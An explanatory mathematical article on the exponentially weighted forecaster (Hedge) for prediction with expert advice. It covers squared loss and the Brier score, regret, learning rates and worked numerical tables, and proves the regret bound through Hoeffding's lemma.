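# The regret bound for the exponentially weighted forecaster (Hedge) under bounded squared loss

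## What problem does the forecaster face, and what does regret measure?

Prediction with expert advice is a mathematical model of forecasting in which a forecaster hears the forecasts of several experts before making each of their own. It belongs to online learning, the branch of machine learning that studies methods that repeatedly predict, observe the outcome and adjust. The best-known method for the problem averages the experts' forecasts, giving each expert a weight that shrinks exponentially as that expert's past errors add up. Researchers call it the exponentially weighted forecaster, and many use the name Hedge for the same weights and their analysis. The main result is that, over any sequence of events, the forecaster's total error can exceed the best expert's by no more than a limit given by a short formula.

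### The protocol

In this model, an expert is any source of forecasts, such as a meteorologist, a statistical model, a bookmaker's odds or a rule that gives the same number every day. There are k experts and T rounds, and T is called the horizon. *How to Use Expert Advice* (Cesa-Bianchi, Freund and colleagues, 1997) uses the example of having to state a probability every morning that it will rain that day. Round t goes as follows.

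1. Each expert i announces a forecast f(i,t), a number between 0 and 1.
2. The forecaster looks at all k forecasts, and at the record of earlier rounds, and announces a forecast p(t), also between 0 and 1.
3. The outcome y(t) appears: 1 if it rains, 0 if it stays dry.
4. The forecaster and every expert receive a score for that round.

*Prediction, Learning, and Games* (Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi, 2006) gives a general version with the same four steps that allows other kinds of forecast and outcome. For instance, an outcome can be any number in [0,1], such as the fraction of the day during which it rained, instead of just yes or no.

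Step 4 gives the forecaster more information than many real decisions do, because the forecaster learns how every expert did, including those whose advice it ignored. A commuter who tries one route a day learns only how long that route took, and so faces a different and harder problem. But the forecaster need not know how the experts work, and an expert may have private information.

### Squared loss and the Brier score

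The score in step 4 is the squared loss, (p − y)², where p is the forecast and y is the outcome, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.7 scores (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 if it rains and (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 if it does not. A forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way.

Squared loss rewards honest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster believes that rain has probability q but announces p. The forecaster's expected loss is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The last term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p = q, so the forecaster does best by announcing q. Brier (1950) made this point in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau and wanted a score that gave forecasters no reason to hedge or play the system.

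For probability forecasts, people usually call the squared loss the Brier score, but that name covers two formulas. *ForecastBench* (2024), a benchmark for AI forecasters, and *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a technical report on an AI forecasting system, use the one-term form (p − y)². Brier's own formula adds up the squared errors over every possible outcome, such as "rain" and "no rain". If an event forecast at 70% happens, the summed form gives (1 − 0.7)² + (0 − 0.3)² = 0.18, an example from the *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* of Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, while the one-term form gives 0.09. For yes/no events the summed score is always double the one-term score because the errors on the two outcomes have the same size, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* shows. The summed score therefore runs from 0 to 2 and the one-term score from 0 to 1,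 and someone who always forecasts 50% gets 0.5 on the first and 0.25 on the second.

The summed form is most useful with three or more outcomes. *Prediction with expert advice for the Brier game* (Vovk and Zhdanov, 2007) gives the example of a forecast of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, which scores 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 3/8 when the outcome with probability 1/2 occurs. Below, squared loss and Brier score mean the one-term form unless the text mentions the summed form. With two outcomes, regret in the summed form is also double, so a guarantee and published scores must be on the same scale before they are compared.

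Cumulative loss is the running total. For expert i after T rounds it is

L(i,T) = (f(i,1) − y(1))² + … + (f(i,T) − y(T))²,

and L(T), without an expert's index, is the same sum for the forecaster. Published Brier scores are normally averages over questions, so the cumulative loss is T times the Brier score. The table follows two experts over four days. The forecaster in it simply takes the midpoint of the two forecasts, a cruder method than the exponential weights.

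| Day | Outcome | Expert A | Loss | Expert B | Loss | Forecaster | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.3 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.7 | 0.09 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.4 | 0.36 |
| Total | | | 0.37 | | 1.09 | | 0.63 |

### Why nobody can promise accuracy

The classical statistical approach assumes that a stable random process generates the outcomes, estimates that process from past data, and forecasts accordingly. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi drop this assumption and allow the outcomes to be deterministic, random, or chosen by a hostile mechanism that reacts to the forecaster's behaviour. Haussler, Kivinen and Warmuth (1998), in *Sequential Prediction of Individual Sequences Under General Loss Functions*, also assume nothing about the process, and judge a method by its worst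 result over all possible sequences.

The analysis makes no assumption about how the experts choose their forecasts either. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues describe the problem as a game against an adversary who picks both the experts' forecasts and the outcomes. Experts may therefore copy one another, or predict well for a year and then badly. This is useful because a guarantee that holds for every sequence holds for the one that actually occurs, so the user doesn't have to verify any assumption about the weather or the stock market.

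No forecaster can guarantee low loss in this setting. Suppose an opponent sees each forecast p(t), then makes it rain if p(t) is 0.5 or less and keeps it dry otherwise. The forecast is off by at least 0.5 every day, so the loss is at least 0.25 a day and at least T/4 in total. Making the opponent choose first doesn't help if the forecaster follows a deterministic rule, because the opponent can work out the forecast in advance. Even if a fair coin decides the outcomes instead, the formula above with q = 0.5 gives any forecast p an expected loss of (p − 0.5)² + 0.25, which is at least 0.25. A forecaster who always says 0.5 loses exactly T/4 on yes/no events. The best possible guarantee on absolute loss is therefore useless, because a forecaster with no information can achieve it.

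### Regret

*Online Learning* (Orabona, 2019) motivates regret by starting with an easy case, in which the outcomes are independent draws from one fixed distribution on [0,1]. Someone who knew the distribution would forecast its mean every time and lose, on average, its variance σ² per round. No one can do better on average, so the sensible measure over T rounds is the loss in excess of σ²T. This is also the expected loss of the best fixed forecast. The best fixed forecast in hindsight is still defined when there is no distribution, so a forecaster's loss can be compared with that forecast's loss without assuming one.

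With k experts, the comparison is with whichever expert turns out to have the smallest cumulative loss:

regret after T rounds = L(T) − (the smallest of L(1,T), …, L(k,T)).

In the table, the best expert, A, has a total loss of 0.37 and the forecaster has 0.63, so the regret is 0.26. Regret can also be negative. If one expert always predicts 0, another always predicts 1, and two of four days are rainy, each expert loses 2. A forecaster who always predicts 0.5 loses 1, so the regret is −1.

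According to Orabona's history of the term, the statistician Leonard Savage proposed the idea behind regret in 1951, for single decisions. Savage called the quantity "loss" and disliked "regret" as a term "charged with emotion". The name "regret" seems to have come from John Milnor in the same year, and James Hannan extended the idea to repeated games in 1957.

Regret compares the forecaster with the best single expert rather than with a more demanding benchmark. *Learning, Regret minimization, and Equilibria*, by Blum and Mansour, motivates this choice with a story about selling a sophisticated forecasting method to a client. The seller wants to avoid the embarrassment of hearing from the client that some simple alternative would have done much better. Following the same expert throughout is about the simplest alternative.

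There is also a mathematical reason not to use a more demanding yardstick. The natural candidate is the loss of someone who follows the best expert on each separate day. In the table, this person would follow B on day 2 and A on the other days, and would lose 0.25 instead of 0.37. But no method can keep up with such a person in general, as Blum and Mansour prove. Their forecaster spreads probability over k options in each round, so at least one option gets probability 1/k or less. Suppose that option has loss 0 and all the others have loss 1. The forecaster's expected loss is then at least 1 − 1/k in every round, while the person with perfect hindsight loses nothing, so the gap after T rounds is at least T(1 − 1/k). With ten options, the gap grows by at least 0.9 per round.

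The same thing happens with averaged forecasts and squared loss. With the two experts who always say 0 and always say 1, one is exactly right each day, so perfect switching has zero loss, whereas the opponent of the previous section can force a loss of T/4 on the forecaster. There are k^T ways to choose an expert for every day, enough that some will fit any sequence of outcomes after the fact, but only k ways to choose one expert for the whole period. An opponent who mixes wet and dry days to increase the forecaster's loss also causes both constant experts to incur losses, so the loss of the best single expert rises with the difficulty of the sequence.

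Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues make the same point about sequences in general, though they measure loss by the absolute error |p − y|. Most sequences look random to the forecaster, but if there are not too many experts, they look random to the experts as well, so the forecaster does not do much worse than any of them. The difficult sequences have a pattern that one expert predicts well, and the forecaster must quickly identify that expert.

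This is why definitions of regret specify what the forecaster is compared with. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (Seldin, 2025) uses the best prediction rule in hindsight "out of a restricted set". That set can be harder to compete with than the k experts alone, as when it contains all fixed mixtures of them. If every expert is bad, a forecaster with tiny regret may be just as bad, because regret measures how well the forecaster uses the advice, not how good the advice is.

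### Regret per round

Dividing the regret by T gives the forecaster's average loss minus the best expert's average loss. For probability forecasts, this is the difference between two Brier scores. In the table, it is 0.26/4 = 0.065.

Suppose a method's regret after T rounds never exceeds √T. Its regret is then at most 10 after 100 rounds, 100 after 10,000 rounds and 1,000 after a million, so its average regret per round is at most 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001 respectively. The bound on the total keeps growing, but the bound on the average is √T/T = 1/√T, which tends to zero. Any bound that grows more slowly than T also gives an average that tends to zero. By contrast, a regret of 0.05T leaves the forecaster behind by an average of 0.05 per round however long the process runs. Researchers call a method "no-regret" if its regret grows more slowly than T. The term is somewhat misleading, because the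 total regret of such a method may well go to infinity.

### Bounded and convex losses

The guarantee for exponential weights rests on two properties of the loss.

A loss is bounded if it always stays within some fixed interval, here [0,1]. Squared loss stays in [0,1] when p and y both do, because they then differ by at most 1. It can exceed 1 for temperature forecasts in degrees, where an error of 12 degrees gives a loss of 144. The logarithmic loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened, is unbounded even when the forecasts are probabilities. It is about 2.3 if that probability was 0.1 and about 6.9 if it was 0.001, and it has no upper limit, so one round could undo any lead.

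A loss is convex (in the forecast) if the loss of an average forecast is never more than the average of the losses. Let one expert say 0.2 and another 0.8, and let it rain. Their losses are 0.64 and 0.04, which average 0.34. The average forecast is 0.5, and its loss is only 0.25. For squared loss this is no accident of the numbers. If the weights w(i) are non-negative and sum to 1, and p is the weighted average of the forecasts f(i), then

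weighted average of the losses − loss of p = the sum over i of w(i) × (f(i) − p)².

This follows from writing f(i) − y as (f(i) − p) + (p − y), squaring it and averaging; the cross terms cancel because the deviations from p average to zero. The right-hand side is the variance of the forecasts, which cannot be negative and is 0.34 − 0.25 = 0.09 in the example. So squared loss is convex, and the more the experts disagree, the more the forecaster gains by averaging their forecasts. Jensen's inequality is the general statement for any convex function and any weights.

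Scoring forecasts only as right or wrong breaks this property. Suppose the loss is 1 if the forecast falls on the wrong side of 0.5 and 0 if not, and it rains after forecasts of 0.1 and 0.6. The losses are 1 and 0, which average 0.5, but the average forecast of 0.35 is also on the wrong side, so its loss is 1.

Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove the central result for losses with both properties. If the learning rate, which sets how fast an expert's weight falls, is suited to the number of rounds, T, then the cumulative loss of the exponentially weighted forecaster over those rounds exceeds that of the best single expert by at most √((T/2) ln k), where ln is the natural logarithm. This holds for any outcomes and any expert forecasts. With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the bound is about 33.9, or 0.034 per round.

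## How does the forecaster turn past losses into weights?

The exponentially weighted forecaster keeps a weight for each expert and, after every round, shrinks it by a factor that depends on the expert's loss in that round.

### The algorithm

Before the first round, the forecaster picks a learning rate η > 0 and gives every expert the weight w(i,0) = 1. Round t then goes as follows.

1. Collect the forecasts f(1,t), …, f(k,t).
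2. Add up the current weights to get the total weight, W(t−1) = w(1,t−1) + … + w(k,t−1).
3. Announce p(t) = [w(1,t−1) f(1,t) + … + w(k,t−1) f(k,t)] / W(t−1).
4. Observe the outcome y(t) and compute each expert's loss, (f(i,t) − y(t))².
5. Multiply each weight by the exponential of −η times that loss: w(i,t) = w(i,t−1) × exp(−η (f(i,t) − y(t))²).

Here exp(x) means e to the power x, with e ≈ 2.718. An expert with no loss in a round keeps the same weight. If η = 1, a loss of 0.25 multiplies the weight by 0.779 and a loss of 1 multiplies it by 0.368. The factor is never zero, so an expert that starts badly can still recover.

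After t rounds, the weight is a product of t such factors. Multiplying exponentials adds their exponents, and the losses in the exponents add up to the cumulative loss, so

w(i,t) = exp(−η × loss in round 1) × … × exp(−η × loss in round t) = exp(−η L(i,t)).

The algorithm is easier to run with the product and easier to analyse with exp(−η L). Because the two forms are equal, the order of the losses doesn't matter, and a bad forecast a year ago lowers an expert's weight today as much as an equally bad one yesterday.

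### Why only the experts' losses matter

It would be natural for the weights to depend on the forecaster's own record too. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi begin with a more general recipe, in which an expert's weight is some increasing function of the forecaster's regret towards that expert, L(t−1) − L(i,t−1). An expert who has done much better than the forecaster then gets a large weight. If the function is the exponential, the weight is

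exp(η (L(t−1) − L(i,t−1))) = exp(η L(t−1)) × exp(−η L(i,t−1)).

The factor exp(η L(t−1)) is the same for every expert, so it cancels from the numerator and denominator of the fraction in step 3, leaving only the experts' losses.

With other functions of the regret, the weights depend on the forecaster's own earlier predictions. For example, one of the polynomial rules that Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi also analyse sets the weight equal to the regret when the regret is positive and to zero otherwise. An expert who is behind the forecaster then gets no weight, and whether an expert is behind depends on what the forecaster predicted in earlier rounds.

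Exponential weights depend on past rounds only through each expert's cumulative loss. Adding the same amount to every expert's cumulative loss leaves the normalized weights unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between those losses. This is useful in code, where standard floating-point arithmetic rounds exp(−1000) to zero. Subtracting the smallest cumulative loss from all of them before taking exponentials avoids the problem without changing the forecasts.

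### What the learning rate does

The ratio of one expert's weight to another's is exp(η × lead), where the lead is how much lower the first expert's cumulative loss is. With a lead of 1, the first expert has about 1.01 times the other's weight when η = 0.01, 2.7 times when η = 1, and 22,000 times when η = 10.

When η is near 0, the weights stay almost equal for a long time and the forecast is close to the plain average of all the experts. When η is very large, the expert with the smallest cumulative loss L has nearly all the weight, so the forecaster nearly copies the current leader. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues describe the same trade-off with the parameter β = exp(−η), which makes each weight β^L. A small β quickly cuts the weights of poor predictors, while a β close to 1 lets more experts influence the forecast for longer. The best value depends on the circumstances, and a suitable one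 can be derived from the regret bound.

### Why not simply copy the leader?

Copying the expert with the smallest cumulative loss so far can fail badly even with two experts, though it needs no learning rate.

Suppose one expert always says 0, the other always says 1, and the forecaster copies the leader, choosing the first expert when they are tied. The opponent from the previous section makes it rain (outcome 1) if the forecast is 0.5 or less and keeps it dry (outcome 0) otherwise. In round 1 the experts are tied, so the forecaster says 0, it rains, and the forecaster loses 1. The second expert now leads, so in round 2 the forecaster says 1, it stays dry, and the forecaster loses 1 again. The experts are tied once more and the cycle repeats, with the outcomes alternating between 1 and 0. After an even number of rounds T, the forecaster has lost T and each expert has lost T/2, so the regret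 is T/2, or 500 after 1,000 rounds.

Predicting 0.5 in a tie reduces the forecaster's regret, but the regret still grows in proportion to T. The forecaster then loses 0.25 in every odd round and 1 in every even round, so its regret is T/8. Any predictable rule that copies one of these two experts also has regret proportional to T, because an opponent can make the copied expert wrong every time, while the better of the two is wrong in at most half of the rounds. Copying an expert drawn at random avoids this problem, though the guarantee then applies to the expected loss.

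Against the same opponent, the exponentially weighted forecaster with η = 1 gives the experts equal weights in odd rounds, so it forecasts 0.5 and loses 0.25. In even rounds the second expert leads by 1, the weights are in the ratio 1 to 0.368, and the forecast is 1/1.368 = 0.731. It stays dry, so the loss is 0.534. Over 1,000 rounds the total loss is about 392, less than the 500 that each expert loses. A lead of 1 moves the copying forecaster from one extreme to the other, but moves the weighted average only from 0.5 to 0.731.

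Copying the leader does work in some settings. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi consider squared loss when every constant forecast counts as an expert, not just 0 and 1. The leader is then the average of the past outcomes, and one more outcome moves that average by an amount that shrinks like 1/t. They show that the regret is at most 8(1 + ln T), which is far below T/2 for large T. The regret stays small because the forecast changes little from one round to the next. Exponential weights with a moderate η keep these changes small for any finite set of experts.

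### A worked example

Suppose that three experts always predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, the outcomes are 1, 1, 0 and 1, and η = 1. When it rains (outcome 1), the experts lose 0.01, 0.25 and 0.64, and when it is dry (outcome 0), they lose 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04. The first table lists the forecaster's weights at the start of each round and the resulting forecast.

| Round | Weight of "0.9" | Weight of "0.5" | Weight of "0.2" | Total weight | Forecast |
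|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.533 |
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.779 | 0.527 | 2.296 | 0.604 |
| 3 | 0.980 | 0.607 | 0.278 | 1.865 | 0.666 |
| 4 | 0.436 | 0.472 | 0.267 | 1.176 | 0.580 |
| After round 4 | 0.432 | 0.368 | 0.141 | 0.940 | |

For example, the forecast for round 2 is the weighted average (0.990 × 0.9 + 0.779 × 0.5 + 0.527 × 0.2) / 2.296 = 0.604.

| Round | Outcome | "0.9" | "0.5" | "0.2" | Forecaster |
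|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.218 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.157 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.443 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.64 | 0.176 |
| Total | | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.96 | 0.994 |

The best expert is "0.9" with a total loss of 0.84, so the regret is 0.994 − 0.84 = 0.154.

Two wet days raise the forecast from 0.533 to 0.666. The dry day then cuts the "0.9" expert's weight by more than half and puts "0.5" in the lead, with a cumulative loss of 0.75 against 0.83. The forecast drops only to 0.580 because the two experts still have similar weights. A forecaster who copied the leader would have said 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 in rounds 2 to 4 and lost 1.07 over those rounds, while the weighted average lost 0.776. Starting with the same 0.533 forecast in round 1 would have brought the copying forecaster's total to 1.288.

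On these four days, a smaller η would have given an even lower loss. With η close to 0, the forecast is always the plain average, 0.533, and the total loss is 0.938, compared with 1.182 for η = 10. But the plain average never improves, so if the same four days repeat a hundred times, its regret grows by 0.098 with each repetition and reaches 9.8. With η = 1, the "0.9" expert has 99% of the weight after 29 repetitions, and from then on the forecaster's loss is almost the same as that expert's.

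### Where the rule came from

The exponential rule grew out of a simpler problem, in which the experts and the forecaster predict only yes or no and a loss is a mistake. If one expert is known to be perfect, the forecaster can drop each expert at its first mistake and follow the majority of the rest. Each mistake by the forecaster removes at least half of the remaining experts, so with k experts the forecaster makes at most log₂ k mistakes, or three when k is ten. This is the Halving Algorithm, a type of scheme that Barzdin and Freivalds had studied by 1972. If no expert is perfect, however, the forecaster eventually runs out of experts.

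Littlestone and Warmuth (1992), in *The Weighted Majority Algorithm*, a report on work they had first presented in 1989, replaced the dismissal with a penalty. An expert who is wrong has its weight multiplied by a fixed β between 0 and 1, and the forecaster sides with the answer that has more weight behind it. With β = 0 this is the Halving Algorithm again. The analysis follows the total weight. Whenever the forecaster is wrong, at least half of the weight was on the wrong side, so the total falls to at most (1 + β)/2 of what it was. But the total can't fall below the weight of the best expert, which is β^m after m mistakes. Putting the two together, the forecaster makes at most

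(ln k + m ln(1/β)) / ln(2/(1 + β))

mistakes. With ten experts, β = 1/2 and a best expert that makes 20 mistakes, the limit is 56.

Littlestone and Warmuth also studied a version in which forecasts and outcomes can be any numbers in [0,1], the loss is the absolute error, and the forecaster predicts the weighted average. Its bound has 1 − β in place of ln(2/(1 + β)), which lowers the bound of 56 to about 32. As β approaches 1, the new bound approaches half the old one. They noted that DeSantis, Markowsky and Wegman had used a similar algorithm in 1988 to merge probability distributions.

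That work used logarithmic loss, for which the exponential rule with η = 1 is Bayes' rule. With this loss, exp(−loss) is the probability that the expert gave to what happened, and a Bayesian updates the credence in a hypothesis by multiplying it by that probability and normalizing. Vovk's *Aggregating strategies* (1990) constructs a strategy for general losses that has both the Weighted Majority Algorithm and the Bayesian rule as special cases. The strategy combines the experts' forecasts by a rule other than averaging, which gives a better constant for squared loss.

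In a paper that first appeared in 1993, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues bounded the regret, which is the difference between the forecaster's loss and the best expert's. Earlier results showed that the ratio of the two losses could approach 1. In the bound for averaged forecasts above, for example, β = 1/2 multiplies the best expert's loss by 1.39, so the regret can grow in proportion to that loss. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues obtained their bound by working out an explicit choice of β, where Vovk had only an implicit one. For absolute loss, the regret then grows no faster than the square root of the number of rounds.

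The name Hedge comes from Freund and Schapire (1995), in *A decision-theoretic generalization of on-line learning and an application to boosting*. They describe a gambler who keeps losing at the races and lets a group of friends bet for him. He divides a fixed sum among them for each race according to how well they have been doing. The gambler has no forecasts to average, only k options, each with a loss in [0,1] that he learns after the race. His own loss is the average of the options' losses, weighted by the shares he gave them. The weights again follow β to the power of the cumulative loss, and they may start unequal if he trusts some friends more than others. In the journal version, Freund and Schapire (1997) explain that their bounds are slightly weaker than the earlier ones but hold for any bounded loss and any kind of decision. The same update also led them to AdaBoost, which combines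 many rough prediction rules into an accurate one.

Several groups arrived at the rule, so credit and names for it vary. In the tutorial slides *Online Learning and Bregman Divergences*, Warmuth (2006) credits Vovk with the weights exp(−η L) for general losses, and Kivinen and Warmuth with forecasting by the plain average under those weights. *Competitive On-line Linear Regression* places Vovk's algorithm in a wide family of "multiplicative weight" or "exponential weight" algorithms, and many authors now use "multiplicative weights" and "Hedge" interchangeably.

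Hedge and the forecaster of this section use the same weights but incur different losses. In the worked example, Hedge with η = 1 would lose the weighted average of the three experts' losses in each round: 0.300, 0.236, 0.513 and 0.250, or 1.299 in total. The forecaster averages the experts' forecasts instead and loses 0.994 in total. Freund and Schapire point out that when the loss is convex, the forecaster's loss is never greater than Hedge's, so any upper bound on Hedge's loss also applies to the forecaster's.

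## Why is the regret at most (ln k)/η + ηT/8?

The exponentially weighted forecaster has a regret bound at every learning rate, including badly chosen ones. Let ℓ(p, y) be any convex loss that stays in [0,1], such as the squared loss. Write L* for the cumulative loss of the best expert, which is the smallest of L(1,T), …, L(k,T). Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi prove that, for any η > 0, any T, any expert forecasts and any outcomes,

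L(T) − L* ≤ (ln k)/η + ηT/8.

The term (ln k)/η arises because the forecaster doesn't know at the start which expert is best. It is added only once, and it shrinks as η grows. The term ηT/8 allows for at most η/8 of additional regret per round. With ten experts and 1,000 rounds, the bound is 231.5 for η = 0.01, 35.5 for η = 0.1 and 127.3 for η = 1. Choosing η to minimise the sum gives the square-root bound.

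The proof needs only logarithms, averages and one lemma about bounded random variables.

### Following the total weight

The proof tracks W(t), the sum of all the experts' weights after round t. It starts at k and never rises, because every update multiplies each weight by at most 1.

The total weight W can't fall below the best expert's own weight. When the forecast turns out badly, experts with a lot of the weight did badly too, and the update cuts their weights. A forecaster with a large total loss must therefore end with a small W(T), which is possible only if even the best expert has a large loss. The analysis of the Weighted Majority Algorithm has the same structure, with mistakes in place of losses.

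ln W is easier to work with than W, because weights multiply from round to round while losses add up. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi call functions of this kind potentials, by a loose analogy with the potential of a dynamical system. They credit the use of potentials in sequential prediction to Hart and Mas-Colell and to Grove, Littlestone and Schuurmans. In his lecture notes, Ranjan (2015) uses (1/η) ln W(t), whose changes are in the same units as the losses.

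### How far the total weight can fall

After T rounds, expert i has weight exp(−η L(i,T)), so

W(T) = exp(−η L(1,T)) + … + exp(−η L(k,T)).

All the terms are positive, so the sum is at least as large as its largest term, which belongs to the expert with the smallest cumulative loss. Hence W(T) ≥ exp(−ηL*). Since W(0) = k, taking logarithms gives the lower bound

ln(W(T)/W(0)) ≥ −ηL* − ln k.

The number of experts enters the proof only through the best expert's initial share of the total weight, which is 1/k. This share produces the ln k in the bound, since −ln(1/k) = ln k.

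### How far it must fall in one round

The ratio W(T)/W(0) is the product of the T one-round ratios W(t)/W(t−1), so its logarithm is the sum of theirs. Fix a round t. Let q(i) = w(i,t−1)/W(t−1) be expert i's share of the total weight when the round begins, and let x(i) = ℓ(f(i,t), y(t)) be that expert's loss in the round. The update multiplies w(i,t−1) by exp(−η x(i)), so

W(t)/W(t−1) = q(1) exp(−η x(1)) + … + q(k) exp(−η x(k)).

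The ratio is thus an average of exp(−η × loss), weighted by the shares. The shares are non-negative and sum to 1, so we can treat them as probabilities. If we draw expert i with probability q(i) and call the drawn expert's loss X, the ratio is the expected value E[exp(−ηX)]. The forecaster doesn't make this draw; we use it only to apply a result from probability theory in the proof.

If η is tiny, exp(−ηX) is close to 1 − ηX, and the logarithm of its average is close to −ηE[X]. In other words, ln W falls by about η times the experts' average loss. The proof has to control the error in this approximation, and Hoeffding's lemma does so. For any random variable X with values in [0,1] and any real number s,

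ln E[exp(sX)] ≤ s E[X] + s²/8.

With s = −η, this becomes

ln(W(t)/W(t−1)) ≤ −η E[X] + η²/8.

### From the experts' average loss to the forecaster's loss

E[X] is the average of the experts' losses, whereas the forecaster incurs the loss of the average forecast p(t). Jensen's inequality connects them. A convex function lies on or above a straight line that touches it at p(t). If g is the slope of that line, then for every expert

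ℓ(f(i,t), y(t)) ≥ ℓ(p(t), y(t)) + g × (f(i,t) − p(t)).

Average this over the experts with the shares q(i). The forecasts f(i,t) average to p(t), so the last term averages to zero, leaving E[X] ≥ ℓ(p(t), y(t)). Multiplying by −η reverses the inequality, and so

ln(W(t)/W(t−1)) ≤ −η ℓ(p(t), y(t)) + η²/8.

This holds for any y(t), even one an opponent chooses after seeing p(t), because the argument does not depend on how y(t) is chosen.

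Convexity enters the proof only here. Hedge loses E[X] itself, so its bound does not need this step.

### Adding up the rounds

Summing over all T rounds gives the upper bound

ln(W(T)/W(0)) ≤ −ηL(T) + η²T/8.

The lower bound on the same quantity was −ηL* − ln k, so −ηL* − ln k ≤ −ηL(T) + η²T/8. Rearranging and dividing by η gives L(T) − L* ≤ (ln k)/η + ηT/8. This completes the argument apart from Hoeffding's lemma. Cesa-Bianchi and Lugosi base this version of the analysis on earlier work by Cesa-Bianchi.

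### Proof of Hoeffding's lemma

Wassily Hoeffding published the lemma in 1963 to bound the probability that a sum of independent random variables is far from its mean. *Concentration of Measure Inequalities in Information Theory, Communications and Coding* (2012) describes the technique, which uses Markov's inequality to bound the probability that a variable U exceeds some level in terms of E[exp(tU)]. The result is only as tight as the available upper bound on ln E[exp(tU)]. The same logarithm appears in the forecasting problem, though nothing there is random.

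The proof below follows *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023). Suppose X takes the values x(1), …, x(k), all in [0,1], with probabilities q(1), …, q(k), and define

ψ(s) = ln E[exp(sX)] = ln [q(1) exp(s x(1)) + … + q(k) exp(s x(k))].

The plan is to expand ψ around s = 0 and bound its second derivative. For each s, define new probabilities

q_s(i) = q(i) exp(s x(i)) / [q(1) exp(s x(1)) + … + q(k) exp(s x(k))].

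These are the old probabilities reweighted by exp(s x(i)) and rescaled to sum to 1. Statisticians call this exponential tilting. A positive s moves probability towards large values of X and a negative s towards small ones, while s = 0 leaves the probabilities unchanged.

Differentiating the logarithm gives

ψ′(s) = q_s(1) x(1) + … + q_s(k) x(k),

which is the mean of X under the tilted probabilities. At s = 0 it equals E[X]. To differentiate again, note that the quotient rule gives q_s(i) × (x(i) − ψ′(s)) as the derivative of q_s(i) with respect to s. Hence

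ψ″(s) = q_s(1) x(1) (x(1) − ψ′(s)) + … + q_s(k) x(k) (x(k) − ψ′(s)),

and multiplying out leaves the mean of X² minus the square of the mean of X, both under q_s. The second derivative is therefore the variance of X under the tilted probabilities.

A random variable X with values in [0,1] has variance at most 1/4, whatever its probabilities. The mean squared distance of X from any number c equals the variance plus (mean − c)², so the variance is at most the mean squared distance from c = 1/2. That is at most 1/4, because no point of [0,1] is more than 1/2 away from 1/2. We need the bound for all probabilities because q_s changes with s.

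By Taylor's theorem, there is some θ between 0 and s with

ψ(s) = ψ(0) + s ψ′(0) + (s²/2) ψ″(θ).

Since ψ(0) = ln 1 = 0, ψ′(0) = E[X] and ψ″(θ) ≤ 1/4, Taylor's theorem gives ψ(s) ≤ s E[X] + s²/8. The 8 in the regret bound is the product of the 2 in the second-order Taylor term and the 4 in the maximum variance, 1/4.

If X lies in [a, b], its variance is at most (b − a)²/4 and the last term becomes s²(b − a)²/8. The regret bound for losses in [0, M] is therefore (ln k)/η + ηM²T/8. We can check this with the summed Brier score, which ranges from 0 to 2. Its losses are double the earlier ones, so halving η leaves the weights unchanged and the regret doubles. Setting M = 2 and replacing η with η/2 in the formula gives exactly twice the old bound.

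*Lean Formalization of Generalization Error Bound by Rademacher Complexity* (2025) includes a version of the lemma in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a mathematical proof.

### The tilted probabilities are the next round's weights

In the forecasting problem s = −η, and the tilted probability of expert i is

q(i) exp(−η x(i)) / [q(1) exp(−η x(1)) + … + q(k) exp(−η x(k))] = w(i,t)/W(t),

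which is expert i's share of the weight in the next round. So as s moves from 0 to −η, the probabilities in the proof move continuously from the shares before the update to the shares after it. Hoeffding's lemma works by bounding the variance of the experts' losses all along this path.

The derivative ψ′ is the experts' average loss in round t, weighted by the old shares at s = 0 and by the new shares at s = −η. Since ψ″ is a variance, it is never negative, so the update never increases that round's average loss. Since ψ″ is also at most 1/4, the update lowers that loss by at most η/4. A small η therefore limits how much the forecaster can adjust after a single outcome.

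In round 3 of the three-expert example, when it stayed dry, the experts' losses were 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04. Their average is 0.513 under the old shares of 52.6%, 32.5% and 14.9%, and 0.410 under the updated shares of 37.1%, 40.2% and 22.7%. The improvement of 0.103 is well under the limit of 0.25 because the variance of the losses stays at about 0.10 as the shares move from the old values to the new ones.

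### Checking the chain on three experts

The three experts always predict 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, respectively, the outcomes are 1, 1, 0 and 1, and the forecaster uses η = 1. The table compares the change in ln W in each round with the proof's upper bound, −η × (forecaster's loss) + η²/8.

| Round | Experts' average loss | Forecaster's loss | Change in ln W | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.218 | −0.267 | −0.093 |
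| 2 | 0.236 | 0.157 | −0.208 | −0.032 |
| 3 | 0.513 | 0.443 | −0.461 | −0.318 |
| 4 | 0.250 | 0.176 | −0.223 | −0.051 |
| Total | 1.299 | 0.994 | −1.160 | −0.494 |

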